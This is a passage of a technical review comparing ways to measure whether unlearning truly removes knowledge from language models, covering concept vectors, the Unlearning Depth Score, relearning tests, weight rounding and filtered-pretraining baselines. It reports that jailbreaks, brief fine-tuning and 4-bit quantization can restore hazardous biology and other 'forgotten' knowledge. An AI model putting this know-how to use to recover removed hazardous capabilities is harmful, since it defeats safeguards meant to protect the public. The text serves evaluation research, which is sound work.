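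*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) makes such a comparison on 398 public models, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods. It uses the Jacobian lens, which DUMIC also uses to find names in the middle layers. Each prompt points to a forgotten person or thing without naming it, and the test is whether a related token appears among the top tokens in the middle-to-late layers. In most of the models, including those that passed the usual tests of forgetting and general ability, related tokens appeared much more often than in a retain model.

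This rate also predicted how quickly a model would recover its knowledge in later training, but not which facts would come back. If the lens detected individual stored facts, we would expect the rate to predict both. Perhaps the rate mostly reflects how much unlearning changed the model overall, since a model that barely changed would show many related tokens and recover quickly.

### Concept vectors in the weights

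Probes and lenses can find only what a prompt triggers. Applying the unembedding matrix, which converts internal states into token scores, directly to the model's weights requires no prompt. The tokens that score highest for an MLP neuron's output weights show what that neuron promotes. In Llama 2 7B, the top tokens for one neuron in layer 20 include "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry", "Herm" and "wand".

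*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls such weights concept vectors. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 candidates. The researchers discarded 30% of them using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the rest expressed a concept, and checked the best by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed a lot while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 vectors across two models.

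The table shows what several methods did to the vectors in Llama 2. Token overlap is the number of tokens in a vector's top 200 both before and after, divided by the number in either list. The last two columns use ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with its earlier answers, so 1 means no change.

| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity to original vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
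|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| MEMIT, with a dummy answer | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 0.022 | 0.179 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Replacing one of the 200 tokens would give an overlap of 199/201, or 0.990, so gradient difference changed only one or two tokens in a typical list. Yet gradient difference changed the answers far more than destroying the vector did. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning changed the answers by some means other than erasing these vectors.

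A concept's vector gives only limited evidence about the concept as a whole. After Hong and colleagues destroyed the vector, the model's answers about the concept still had an overlap of 0.59 with its original answers, so other weights must contribute, as they acknowledge. Destroying the vector also affected answers about other concepts nearly as much. They chose concepts that had a clear and important vector, so most concepts may be harder to find with this method.

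An intact vector is also harmless if nothing can activate it, so Hong and colleagues measured the activity of ten concept vectors with and without jailbreak prompts. After unlearning with gradient difference, average activity was 2.14 on plain questions and about 3.1 with two hand-written jailbreaks. They conclude that jailbreaks bypass unlearning by reactivating the vectors. But the same prompts raised activity in the original model from 2.50 to between 3.3 and 3.6, so they seem to increase it in any model. More importantly, gradient difference had barely reduced the vectors' activity on plain questions, from 2.50 to 2.14.

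### The Unlearning Depth Score

A stronger test is to give the unlearned model's internal states to a model that still stores the fact and check whether that model can use them. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which Lee and colleagues published in May 2026, does this with activation patching. It needs three models: the unlearned model, a retain model, and the full model, which is the original model before unlearning.

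The test text is a question and its correct answer. The researchers mark the words that state the fact, such as "historical fiction" for an author's genre. They first record the log-probability that the full model assigns to each marked token, given all the text before it.

They next run the full model again, but at one layer they replace its vectors with the retain model's. They do this only at the positions that predict the marked tokens, and the full model's remaining layers then continue from there. The baseline for layer l is the average loss over the marked tokens:

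Δ₁(l) = average of (log p without the patch − log p with retain-model vectors at layer l)

A large Δ₁ means the full model's vectors at that layer contain information about the answer that the retain model's vectors don't. Lee and colleagues count a layer as encoding the knowledge only if Δ₁ is above 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the probability of each token. This threshold excludes noise and avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. In a 16-layer model, about 11 layers usually qualified. Six of the 400 questions had no qualifying layer, so they don't count towards the score.

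The last runs repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's vectors, which gives Δ₂(l). If unlearning erased the fact, these vectors should hurt the prediction as much as the retain model's did. If the fact is intact, they should do no harm. The layer erasure ratio is therefore

LER(l) = Δ₂(l) / Δ₁(l), limited to between 0 and 1

and the score for one question is the average ratio, weighted by the baselines:

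UDS = sum of Δ₁(l) × LER(l) / sum of Δ₁(l)

The model's score is the average over all questions. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retain model.

The "historical fiction" example comes from a model trained to prefer a refusal to the true answer. Lee and colleagues print every second layer:

| Layer | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | LER | Δ₁ × LER | LER by the logit lens |
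|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.299 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.435 | 0.254 |

The baselines add up to 4.249 and the weighted ratios to 0.861, so the score from these layers is 0.861 / 4.249, or about 0.20. The score over all qualifying layers is 0.209. A similar score based on the logit lens is 0.801, which would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone.

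Compared with the full model, the answer's log-probability under the lens at layer 13 was 0.93 lower in the retain model and 2.47 lower in the unlearned model. Unlearning is unlikely to have left less of the fact than there is in the retain model, which never learned it. More likely, it moved the vectors into directions that the last matrix can't decode but the full model's later layers still can.

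At layer 15, the last one, the two methods must give the same result because no layers remain to process the vector. There, the unlearned model's vectors left each token of "historical fiction" about 65% as likely as before, compared with 18% for the retain model's. This fact wasn't hidden very deeply, so unless unlearning had also changed the last matrix, a tester could have found it by giving the model the start of the answer and checking the probability of the next words.

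### Twenty metrics compared

To check the scale, Lee and colleagues scored models trained without some of the 20 TOFU authors in the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained without 10% of the forget set scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. Results were similar for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

They then compared UDS with 19 other metrics in two tests. The first used 60 models, half trained with the forget set and half without it, and measured how often a metric ranked a random pair correctly. The second used 150 models unlearned with eight methods. It measured whether a metric's value stayed the same after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and whether one pass of training on the forget set changed the value by the same amount as it did for a retain model. The table shows seven of the 20 metrics, and 1 is the best result in every column.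 Extraction strength depends on how much of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly.

| Metric | Detecting knowledge | Stability after rounding | Stability after relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
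| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

With only 60 models, the differences in detection between UDS, the truth ratio and the logit lens are too small to rank them with much confidence, though CKA and Fisher information are clearly worse. UDS is more stable than the truth ratio under relearning. When brief training brings hidden knowledge back, a metric based only on the model's outputs jumps, but one that already counted that knowledge should change less. However, the stability tests used a somewhat different set of models for each metric, because they included only models that the metric classed as unlearned and that had kept at least 80% of the full model's usefulness.

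A UDS of 0.77 best separated the 30 models with the knowledge from the 30 without it, and Lee and colleagues suggest this score as a cut-off for considering the knowledge erased. When they chose the best version of each of eight unlearning methods by the usual criteria, only two passed: UNDIAL at 0.871 and AltPO at 0.816. NPO scored 0.619 and plain refusal training scored 0.251.

A model can pass and still retain some of the forget set. The score is roughly proportional to the share of the forget set that the model lacks, so a model that had completely lost 16 of the 20 authors and kept everything about the other four would probably score about 0.8. If the removal were meant to satisfy a privacy request, it would have failed for those four people.

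### Why yes-or-no questions looked different

The score also varied by type of question. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while questions asking for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions each averaged between 0.025 and 0.049. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to someone's name.

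The layout of the test may be a simpler explanation. For yes-or-no questions, the marked word is the first word of the answer, where this model has learned to begin a refusal. For the other questions, an opening such as "The author's full name is" comes before the marked word, so the model is already past the point where it would have refused. If this is right, yes-or-no facts are no more erased than the others, and their scores should fall when the answer begins with a few neutral words.

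### What a high score can miss

A low UDS is good evidence that knowledge remains, because a working model has used the unlearned model's vectors to produce the answer. A high score is less conclusive, because meaningless vectors would also damage the full model's predictions, and capping the ratio at 1 makes that damage look the same as perfect removal. Lee and colleagues recommend checking the model's general abilities as well. That would detect a broken model, but it might not detect the effect of RMU, which produces meaningless vectors on forgotten subjects and leaves most other abilities intact.

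Another limitation is that UDS replaces vectors only at the position that predicts the answer. Geva and colleagues found that models recall facts at the subject's name and that attention later moves them to that position. An unlearned model could in principle get a high score if it still recalled everything at the author's name but no longer moved it to that position.

The evidence is also narrow, since the comparison of metrics used one benchmark about invented authors, one model with a billion parameters, and short answers that each state a single fact. A test for hazardous expertise would need to mark the relevant words in a long explanation or a chain of reasoning, and it's unclear how to do that.

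UDS also requires a retain model, which rarely exists for facts from pretraining. The fallback is to average Δ₂ over all layers and questions without the baseline. On the 150 unlearned models, this gave almost the same ranking as the full method, with a rank correlation of 0.994. The average is therefore good enough for choosing between methods on the same forget set, but it can't show how close any of them came to fully removing the knowledge. In the "historical fiction" example, the loss of 0.436 at the last layer is hard to interpret without the retain model's loss of 1.713.

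Two retain models trained on the same data could give different baselines, because a model's behaviour depends on the order of its training as well as its content. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders and then applied gradient ascent to one of the datasets. The models forgot that dataset at very different rates depending on when they had learned it.

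### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues use CKA and Fisher information as main tools for studying unlearning, although in that comparison both were among the worst metrics at detecting knowledge. They classify forgetting by whether the model also loses knowledge it should keep and whether brief further training restores what it forgot.

| | Brief training restores the forgotten material | Brief training doesn't restore it |
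|---|---|---|
| Other knowledge survives | Reversible, non-catastrophic: typical of a single request | Irreversible, non-catastrophic: the goal |
| Other knowledge collapses too | Reversible, catastrophic: for example, 100 requests at a low learning rate | Irreversible, catastrophic: for example, 100 requests at a high learning rate |

These definitions use only accuracy. Xu and colleagues then use the internal measures to explain the four regimes and predict which one a model is in. Besides CKA and Fisher information, they use principal component analysis (PCA). At each layer, they take the first two principal components of the original model's vectors and calculate how far the average vector has moved in the plane of those components. The mean PCA distance is this movement averaged over all layers.

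The table shows results for Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, after 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code by gradient ascent. Before these requests, its accuracy on this material was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | PCA distance | Accuracy after further training | PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
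| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

After unlearning, accuracy was very low in all three cases, but the distance already distinguished the model that couldn't recover. CKA against the original model likewise stayed high or returned to a high value in the reversible cases and remained low in the irreversible one.

The distance is a much less reliable guide across models and methods. Qwen3-14B's accuracy recovered to 77.0% from a distance of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's stayed at 0.2% from a distance of only 34. Even within the Llama model, accuracy recovered to 77.2% after gradient ascent, at a distance of 2.6, but to just 43.6% after NPO with a higher learning rate, at a distance of only 1.3. Xu and colleagues claim only that the distance is predictive under a fixed procedure, and it seems that the unlearning method must be fixed as well.

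### How CKA can fail one test and pass another

The results don't conflict, because the two studies use CKA for different purposes. Xu and colleagues use it to measure how far a model has moved from the original, where the differences are large. A nearly intact model probably still has most of its knowledge, while brief training is unlikely to repair a model whose vectors have changed drastically.

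Lee and colleagues ask whether a model that still works holds particular facts, and they measure its similarity to a retain model. If C is the CKA between two models at one layer, their erasure score for that layer is

(C(unlearned, retain) − C(full, retain)) / (1 − C(full, retain))

The full and retain models differ only in whether they trained on 20 invented authors, so they are probably very similar. Suppose their CKA is 0.98. An unlearned model with a CKA of 0.985 to the retain model would then score 0.25, and one with 0.995 would score 0.75. A slight change of style could raise CKA by that 0.01 and shift the score by half its range. Fisher information has a similar limitation, because it can show that unlearning has flattened a model's responses everywhere but can't isolate a few facts.

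The two studies also disagree about what it means that brief training changes CKA a lot. Xu and colleagues treat a return towards the original as the sign that forgetting was reversible. Lee and colleagues consider a metric that changes this easily to be unstable, which is why CKA scored 0.013 for relearning.

High similarity to the original is therefore a sign that removal was shallow, but we can't infer erasure from low similarity. This limit applies to the one case where Xu and colleagues report forgetting that seems irreversible but not catastrophic. They used WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights, and then trained the model on unrelated data. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%, while the PCA distance on forget texts stayed near 25.

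Accuracy on the retain set fell by 14 points, so "non-catastrophic" understates the loss. The PCA distance is measured from the original model, so it shows that the vectors for the forgotten material moved and did not move back, but not whether they now resemble those of a model that never saw that material.

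## Measuring how easily removed knowledge returns

A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the removed knowledge comes back. Because the extra training can itself teach the model, the test has to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning.

### Head starts and recovered fractions

One approach is to compare how quickly the unlearned model and a retain model learn the forget set. Researchers give both models the same training on it and count the steps each needs to reach a certain accuracy. If the unlearned model needs 10 steps and the retain model needs 100, something must have remained in the unlearned model's weights that helped it learn faster.

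In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had forgotten TOFU authors through gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but a retain model still learned the answers more slowly. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a better result for NPO with a different optimiser. While the unlearned model was trained on a tenth of the forget set, its answers stayed about as hard to extract as a retain model's.

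Damaged models learn slowly, so slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was erased. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous subjects. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model with ruined abilities isn't robust in any useful sense, and that moving the weights far isn't enough to make removal last.

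Another approach is to fix the amount of training and compare scores afterwards. If U, R and O are the scores of the unlearned, retain and original models after the same further training, then

recovered fraction = (U − R) / (O − R)

The fraction is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the retain model and 1 if it does as well as the original. If the unlearned model scores 55%, the retain model 15% and the original 65%, the fraction is 0.8. The original model needs the extra training too, because practice on one kind of question can raise any model's score.

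Many studies report only how far the score rises during relearning. Xiao and colleagues point out that this is hard to interpret when models start from different levels. A rise from 25% to 55% looks worse than a rise from 40% to 55%, but both models end up with the same accuracy.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Often there is no retain model, especially for facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can do without one. They define removal by asking what would be different if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different, but after perfect unlearning there should be no predictable difference. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the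 unlearning method,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They split a set of independent facts at random into two groups, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. They then train the model on T and test it on V. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, so any recovery on V suggests that unlearning left knowledge in place.

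They did this with three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions from which they had removed near-duplicates. For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but four-option questions to retrain and test the model. For unlearning, they tried gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

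Their recovery rate is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

with both accuracies measured after training on T. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the score for guessing, training on T still brought back most of the years.

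The formula makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is because it ignores guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 52.8%. The recovery rate is 52.8/60, or 0.88. But a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/60, or 0.42. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a corrected rate of 27.8/35, or 0.79. In this example, the unlearning may have removed about a fifth of the knowledge rather than an eighth, but most of the knowledge was only hidden.

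Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge known to remain in a model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning therefore left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%.

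Failing to recover facts is less conclusive than recovering them. Training on T works by reversing a general suppression of answers, so it might not work if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs facts that can't be worked out from one another, so it can't be used for capabilities such as programming.

### Invented facts are easier to remove

The results were quite different when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole model on made-up names and years of birth before applying the same unlearning methods. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%.

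A recovery rate of 35% is close to complete removal once we allow for chance. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate means an accuracy of about 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% in the best of many runs of the same training on T. It was probably only guessing, since picking the best run inflates the figure and the margin of error is about 5.5 points.

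Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that further training can easily reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly found that when models that handle images underwent unlearning, their knowledge of invented people and landmarks, learned in fine-tuning, collapsed much faster than their knowledge of real ones. Ren and colleagues add that models tend to forget recently learned facts during any further training, so part of a drop on TOFU may come from this tendency rather than from the unlearning method.

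Success on TOFU may therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove what a model learned in pretraining. However, the birthday result comes from a single experiment and is fragile. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on T did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result reversed.

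### Improvement without anything to remember

The split into T and V works only if T contains nothing that helps a model answer V. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show how easily this condition can fail. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and trained Phi-1.5 on between 100 and 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known any of the answers, but it still became significantly better at the held-out questions. Perhaps the correct options shared a pattern that the model learned.

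If the same had happened to an unlearned model, it would have looked like recovery. Deeb and Roger ruled this out for the birthdays by testing a model that had never learned them. They couldn't run that test for pretraining facts, so the 88% depends on their judgement that the facts are independent. That judgement seems safe for the years of events but less certain for the other two sets, although a leak large enough to explain the whole result is unlikely.

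Feng and colleagues found that models usually relearned from fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. The measured recovery also depended on the scoring method. After relearning, models that had forgotten hazardous biology regained roughly their original accuracy when the researchers took the most probable letter as the model's answer, but accuracy didn't recover in the same way when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly after NPO.

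Feng and colleagues propose that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may put into the model. In their example, a 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions amount to about 1,430 bits. In principle, such a prompt could contain all the answers it seems to recover. But the 1,500 bits are only an upper limit. The search that produced these prompts used fewer than ten questions, so it could not have encoded the answers to the rest.

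Recovery is stronger evidence that knowledge remained in the model when it takes little training. Feng and colleagues cite work by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered a model's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Those examples don't contain the answers, so they can hardly have taught the model hundreds of facts.

### Similar sentences matter more than similar subjects

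In BLUR, a benchmark for relearning, models recovered a removed subject best when trained on text about related subjects. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that these related texts came in larger sets, and that models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry.

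The next experiment used TOFU to test whether similar sentence structure helps a model relearn what it has forgotten. A Llama 2 model was trained to forget ten authors, then tested on whether it would give their full names when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test. When the forgetting had been done with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the names, while training on the second restored them after a few updates.

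A retain model recovered no names from either set, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights. The first set failed even though its answers contain the authors' names, and one says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A link from a name to a place seems to help little in going from the place to the name, as with the Space Needle facts in the work on ROME.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by looking at the parts of each answer. Gradient ascent had made the standard opening, "The full name of the author is", much less likely, but had reduced the probability of the name itself less. When they supplied the opening, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Relearning from similar sentences probably restores the opening, and the model then produces the name.

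But the two relearning sets differ in more than sentence structure, since the more successful one also asks for the same kind of information as the test. The model may have stopped answering questions about full names, however they are worded, and then started again. Varying the wording of full-name questions about other authors would help separate these explanations. Either would help explain why Deeb and Roger's method works, since their T and V contain different facts in the same format.

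Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, the names no longer came back, even with the opening supplied. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its ROUGE score on the retained authors was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions.

They also report that low-rank adapters restored knowledge faster than full fine-tuning when both started from the same unlearned model, and suggest that the low rank is the reason. However, the adapters were trained with a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, that was 50 times higher. That alone could explain the faster recovery. The comparison tests relearning with adapters, so it doesn't show whether unlearning with adapters is shallow.

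### Private details that come back

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a model reveals when asked directly and what it reveals after further training. They taught Llama 3.2 3B personal details from the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, and applied 19 unlearning methods. They then asked for the details directly, and again after fine-tuning each model on 50 examples. The table shows some of the results when the methods had access to a fifth of the details. The last column uses the formula for the recovered fraction.

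| Model | Direct question | After fine-tuning | Passes through the 50 examples | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 3 | 1 |
| Retain model | 0.02% | 13.1% | 3 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 3 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 | 0.87 |
| Refusals preferred to true answers | 0.0% | 66.0% | 10 | 1.11 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% | 10 | 0.11 |

The recovered fraction is a more informative measure of shallow forgetting than the gap between the two percentages, which Chen and colleagues emphasise. The gap was over 50 points for 15 of the 19 methods, but it was already 46 points in the original model, which had forgotten nothing. Fine-tuning on a few examples seems to make any model that holds such details much better at producing them. The recovered fraction also suggests that forgetting was shallow for most methods.

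Many email addresses at one company follow the same pattern, so even the retain model probably learned to guess some of them from a few examples. The models that had ten passes may have learned to guess better than the retain model, which had three, so their fractions are probably a little too high. The NPO comparison doesn't have this problem.

RMU looks much better than the rest, but it lowered the model's score for answering questions about retained news articles from 27.4 to 8.4. Some of its resistance to fine-tuning may therefore come from damage to the model.

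Recovery was almost the same for details used in unlearning and details left out of it. With gradient difference, it was 53.1% for the first group and 53.3% for the second. Unlearning had evidently trained the model to suppress this kind of detail in general, and fine-tuning reversed that general suppression.

### Whether the recovered answers are real

A higher score on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee that a model can use the knowledge again. An informal study posted on an online forum tested six public versions of Llama 3 8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Training on unrelated maths problems raised the RMU version's biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. A gradient difference version's score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general knowledge score also rose from 24.9% to 54.7%, because that version had been broken and the training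 repaired it.

The researcher also read the models' written answers to see whether the reasoning supported the choice. Most of this checking followed a different intervention, which removed the direction that unlearning had added to the models' internal vectors, as in the earlier work on RMU. Among the answers that changed from wrong to right, the reasoning was sound in only 40% for the RMU version and 47% for a variant of it. In the rest, the text contradicted the choice, didn't support it, or made no sense. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern.

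Even on questions the same models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63% of their answers had sound reasoning. By that standard, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the recovered answers were as good as could be expected from these damaged models. The samples were small, but they suggest that some of the recovery is real, though multiple-choice scores overstate it.

### Data, learning rate and budget

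The choice of training data can change which method looks more robust. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) scored recovery after further training, with lower scores being better. NPO scored slightly better than RMU after training on forgotten material (0.69 against 0.79), but RMU scored much better after training on maths problems (0.32 against 0.60). In the forum study, which used the same collection of maths problems, RMU instead regained 92% of its lost accuracy and NPO about half. Differences in the models or the amount of training may explain the disagreement, but neither result establishes a fixed property of the method.

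Too low a learning rate fails to recover hidden knowledge, and too high a rate can damage the model, so Deeb and Roger tried six rates for each model and kept the best result. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune. When they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, the protected model did as well as the original did after the same training. A single failed attempt at relearning is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially for methods that aim to slow training.

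*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows the effect of a larger training budget. Its method, JensUn, removed facts on five topics. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the topics and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, so a claim of robustness should state the training budget. In an easier test, which trained the model on related material it was supposed to keep, accuracy was 3%, compared with 23% for RMU. These are among the best results for any unlearning method, but without a retain model it's unclear whether the 15% came from returning knowledge or better guessing.

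### Rounding the weights

Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a process called quantization. This can bring knowledge back with no training at all. With N bits per weight, a simple method rounds each weight w in a group to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 200 and unlearning changes another weight from 10 to 12. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds weights to multiples of 25, so both values become 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the multiples are about 1.56 apart, so 10 becomes 9.4 and 12 becomes 12.5.

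A change smaller than the step doesn't always disappear, since a weight close to a boundary may cross it. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries and the step is 25, a change of 2 will move about 8% of them into a different interval. The other 92% round to the same values they would have had without unlearning.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rounding a model's weights brings back knowledge it was trained to forget, using news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning methods designed to protect other knowledge left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text.

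| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retain model | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |

This kind of rounding has a great advantage over relearning as a test because it uses no text, so it can't teach a model anything about Harry Potter. If a model reproduces almost none of the novels before rounding and most of a passage afterward, the text must already have been in its weights.

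Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of knowledge after rounding to low learning rates. Unlearning benchmarks typically use rates of 0.00001 or less, at least ten times lower than in ordinary pretraining, to avoid damaging other abilities. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) also found that typical unlearning updates are too small to cross the rounding boundaries. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher rate on selected parts of the network, NPO's score after rounding fell from 66.0 to 0. However, the higher rate sometimes did serious harm. With gradient ascent, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35 to almost zero.

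Some newer methods withstand quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), models still reproduced little of the forgotten text at 4 bits, although one of the scores for knowledge of its content rose by 9.4 points.

Surviving rounding isn't evidence of erasure, however, because it shows only that the change to the weights was large enough, and a large change can suppress knowledge without deleting it. RMU held up better than NPO under rounding in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, but removing the junk that RMU adds to the internal vectors brings back much of the knowledge.

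*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* argues that unlearning survives rounding better with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning, because adapters concentrate the change in fewer directions and allow higher learning rates. With NPO and training on the retain set, 4-bit rounding lowered the score for retained knowledge about Harry Potter from 60.1 to 50.2 after full fine-tuning, but only from 59.7 to 58.1 with merged adapters. At 4 bits, the model with adapters also reproduced less of the novels, scoring 20.3 compared with 41.2 for the fully fine-tuned model.

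But that second advantage existed before rounding, when the scores were 22.7 and 54.6. Rounding made both models reproduce less of the text. The fully fine-tuned models in this study mostly didn't regain forgotten text at 4 bits, so there was little recovery for the adapters to prevent. Some of those models had hardly forgotten anything. On news articles, adapters trained with NPO removed less text than full fine-tuning, both before and after rounding.

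The study is therefore good evidence that adapters can protect a model's other abilities when a company rounds the weights, but not that they remove knowledge more deeply. It also can't show that the adapters' low rank caused the benefit, because they also had higher learning rates.

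## Comparison with models that never learned the material

A model that has never read about hazardous biology will still answer some multiple-choice questions on it correctly, and it can learn the subject from the right texts. Researchers therefore need to compare an unlearned model with a retain model, which is trained without the material. If the knowledge came from pretraining, they have to pretrain the retain model from scratch.

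A few teams have trained such models by filtering the pretraining data, removing documents on a subject before training begins. They mostly wanted safer models, but these can also serve as baselines for measuring what knowledge removal leaves behind.

### Deep Ignorance

Casper proposed curating the training data of high-stakes models in 2023. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filter uses a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document containing at least two of the terms goes to a small classifier, which labels the whole text as hazardous or not. Over 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

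The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, all with the same design and each on 550 billion tokens. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

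Models trained on filtered data are only approximate retain models. Dropping every document that contains two listed words also removes harmless biology, and hazardous text that avoids those words stays in. Filters also vary a lot in how much they remove. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about weapons of mass destruction (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025), accuracy on harmful questions fell by only 33%, measured relative to guessing.

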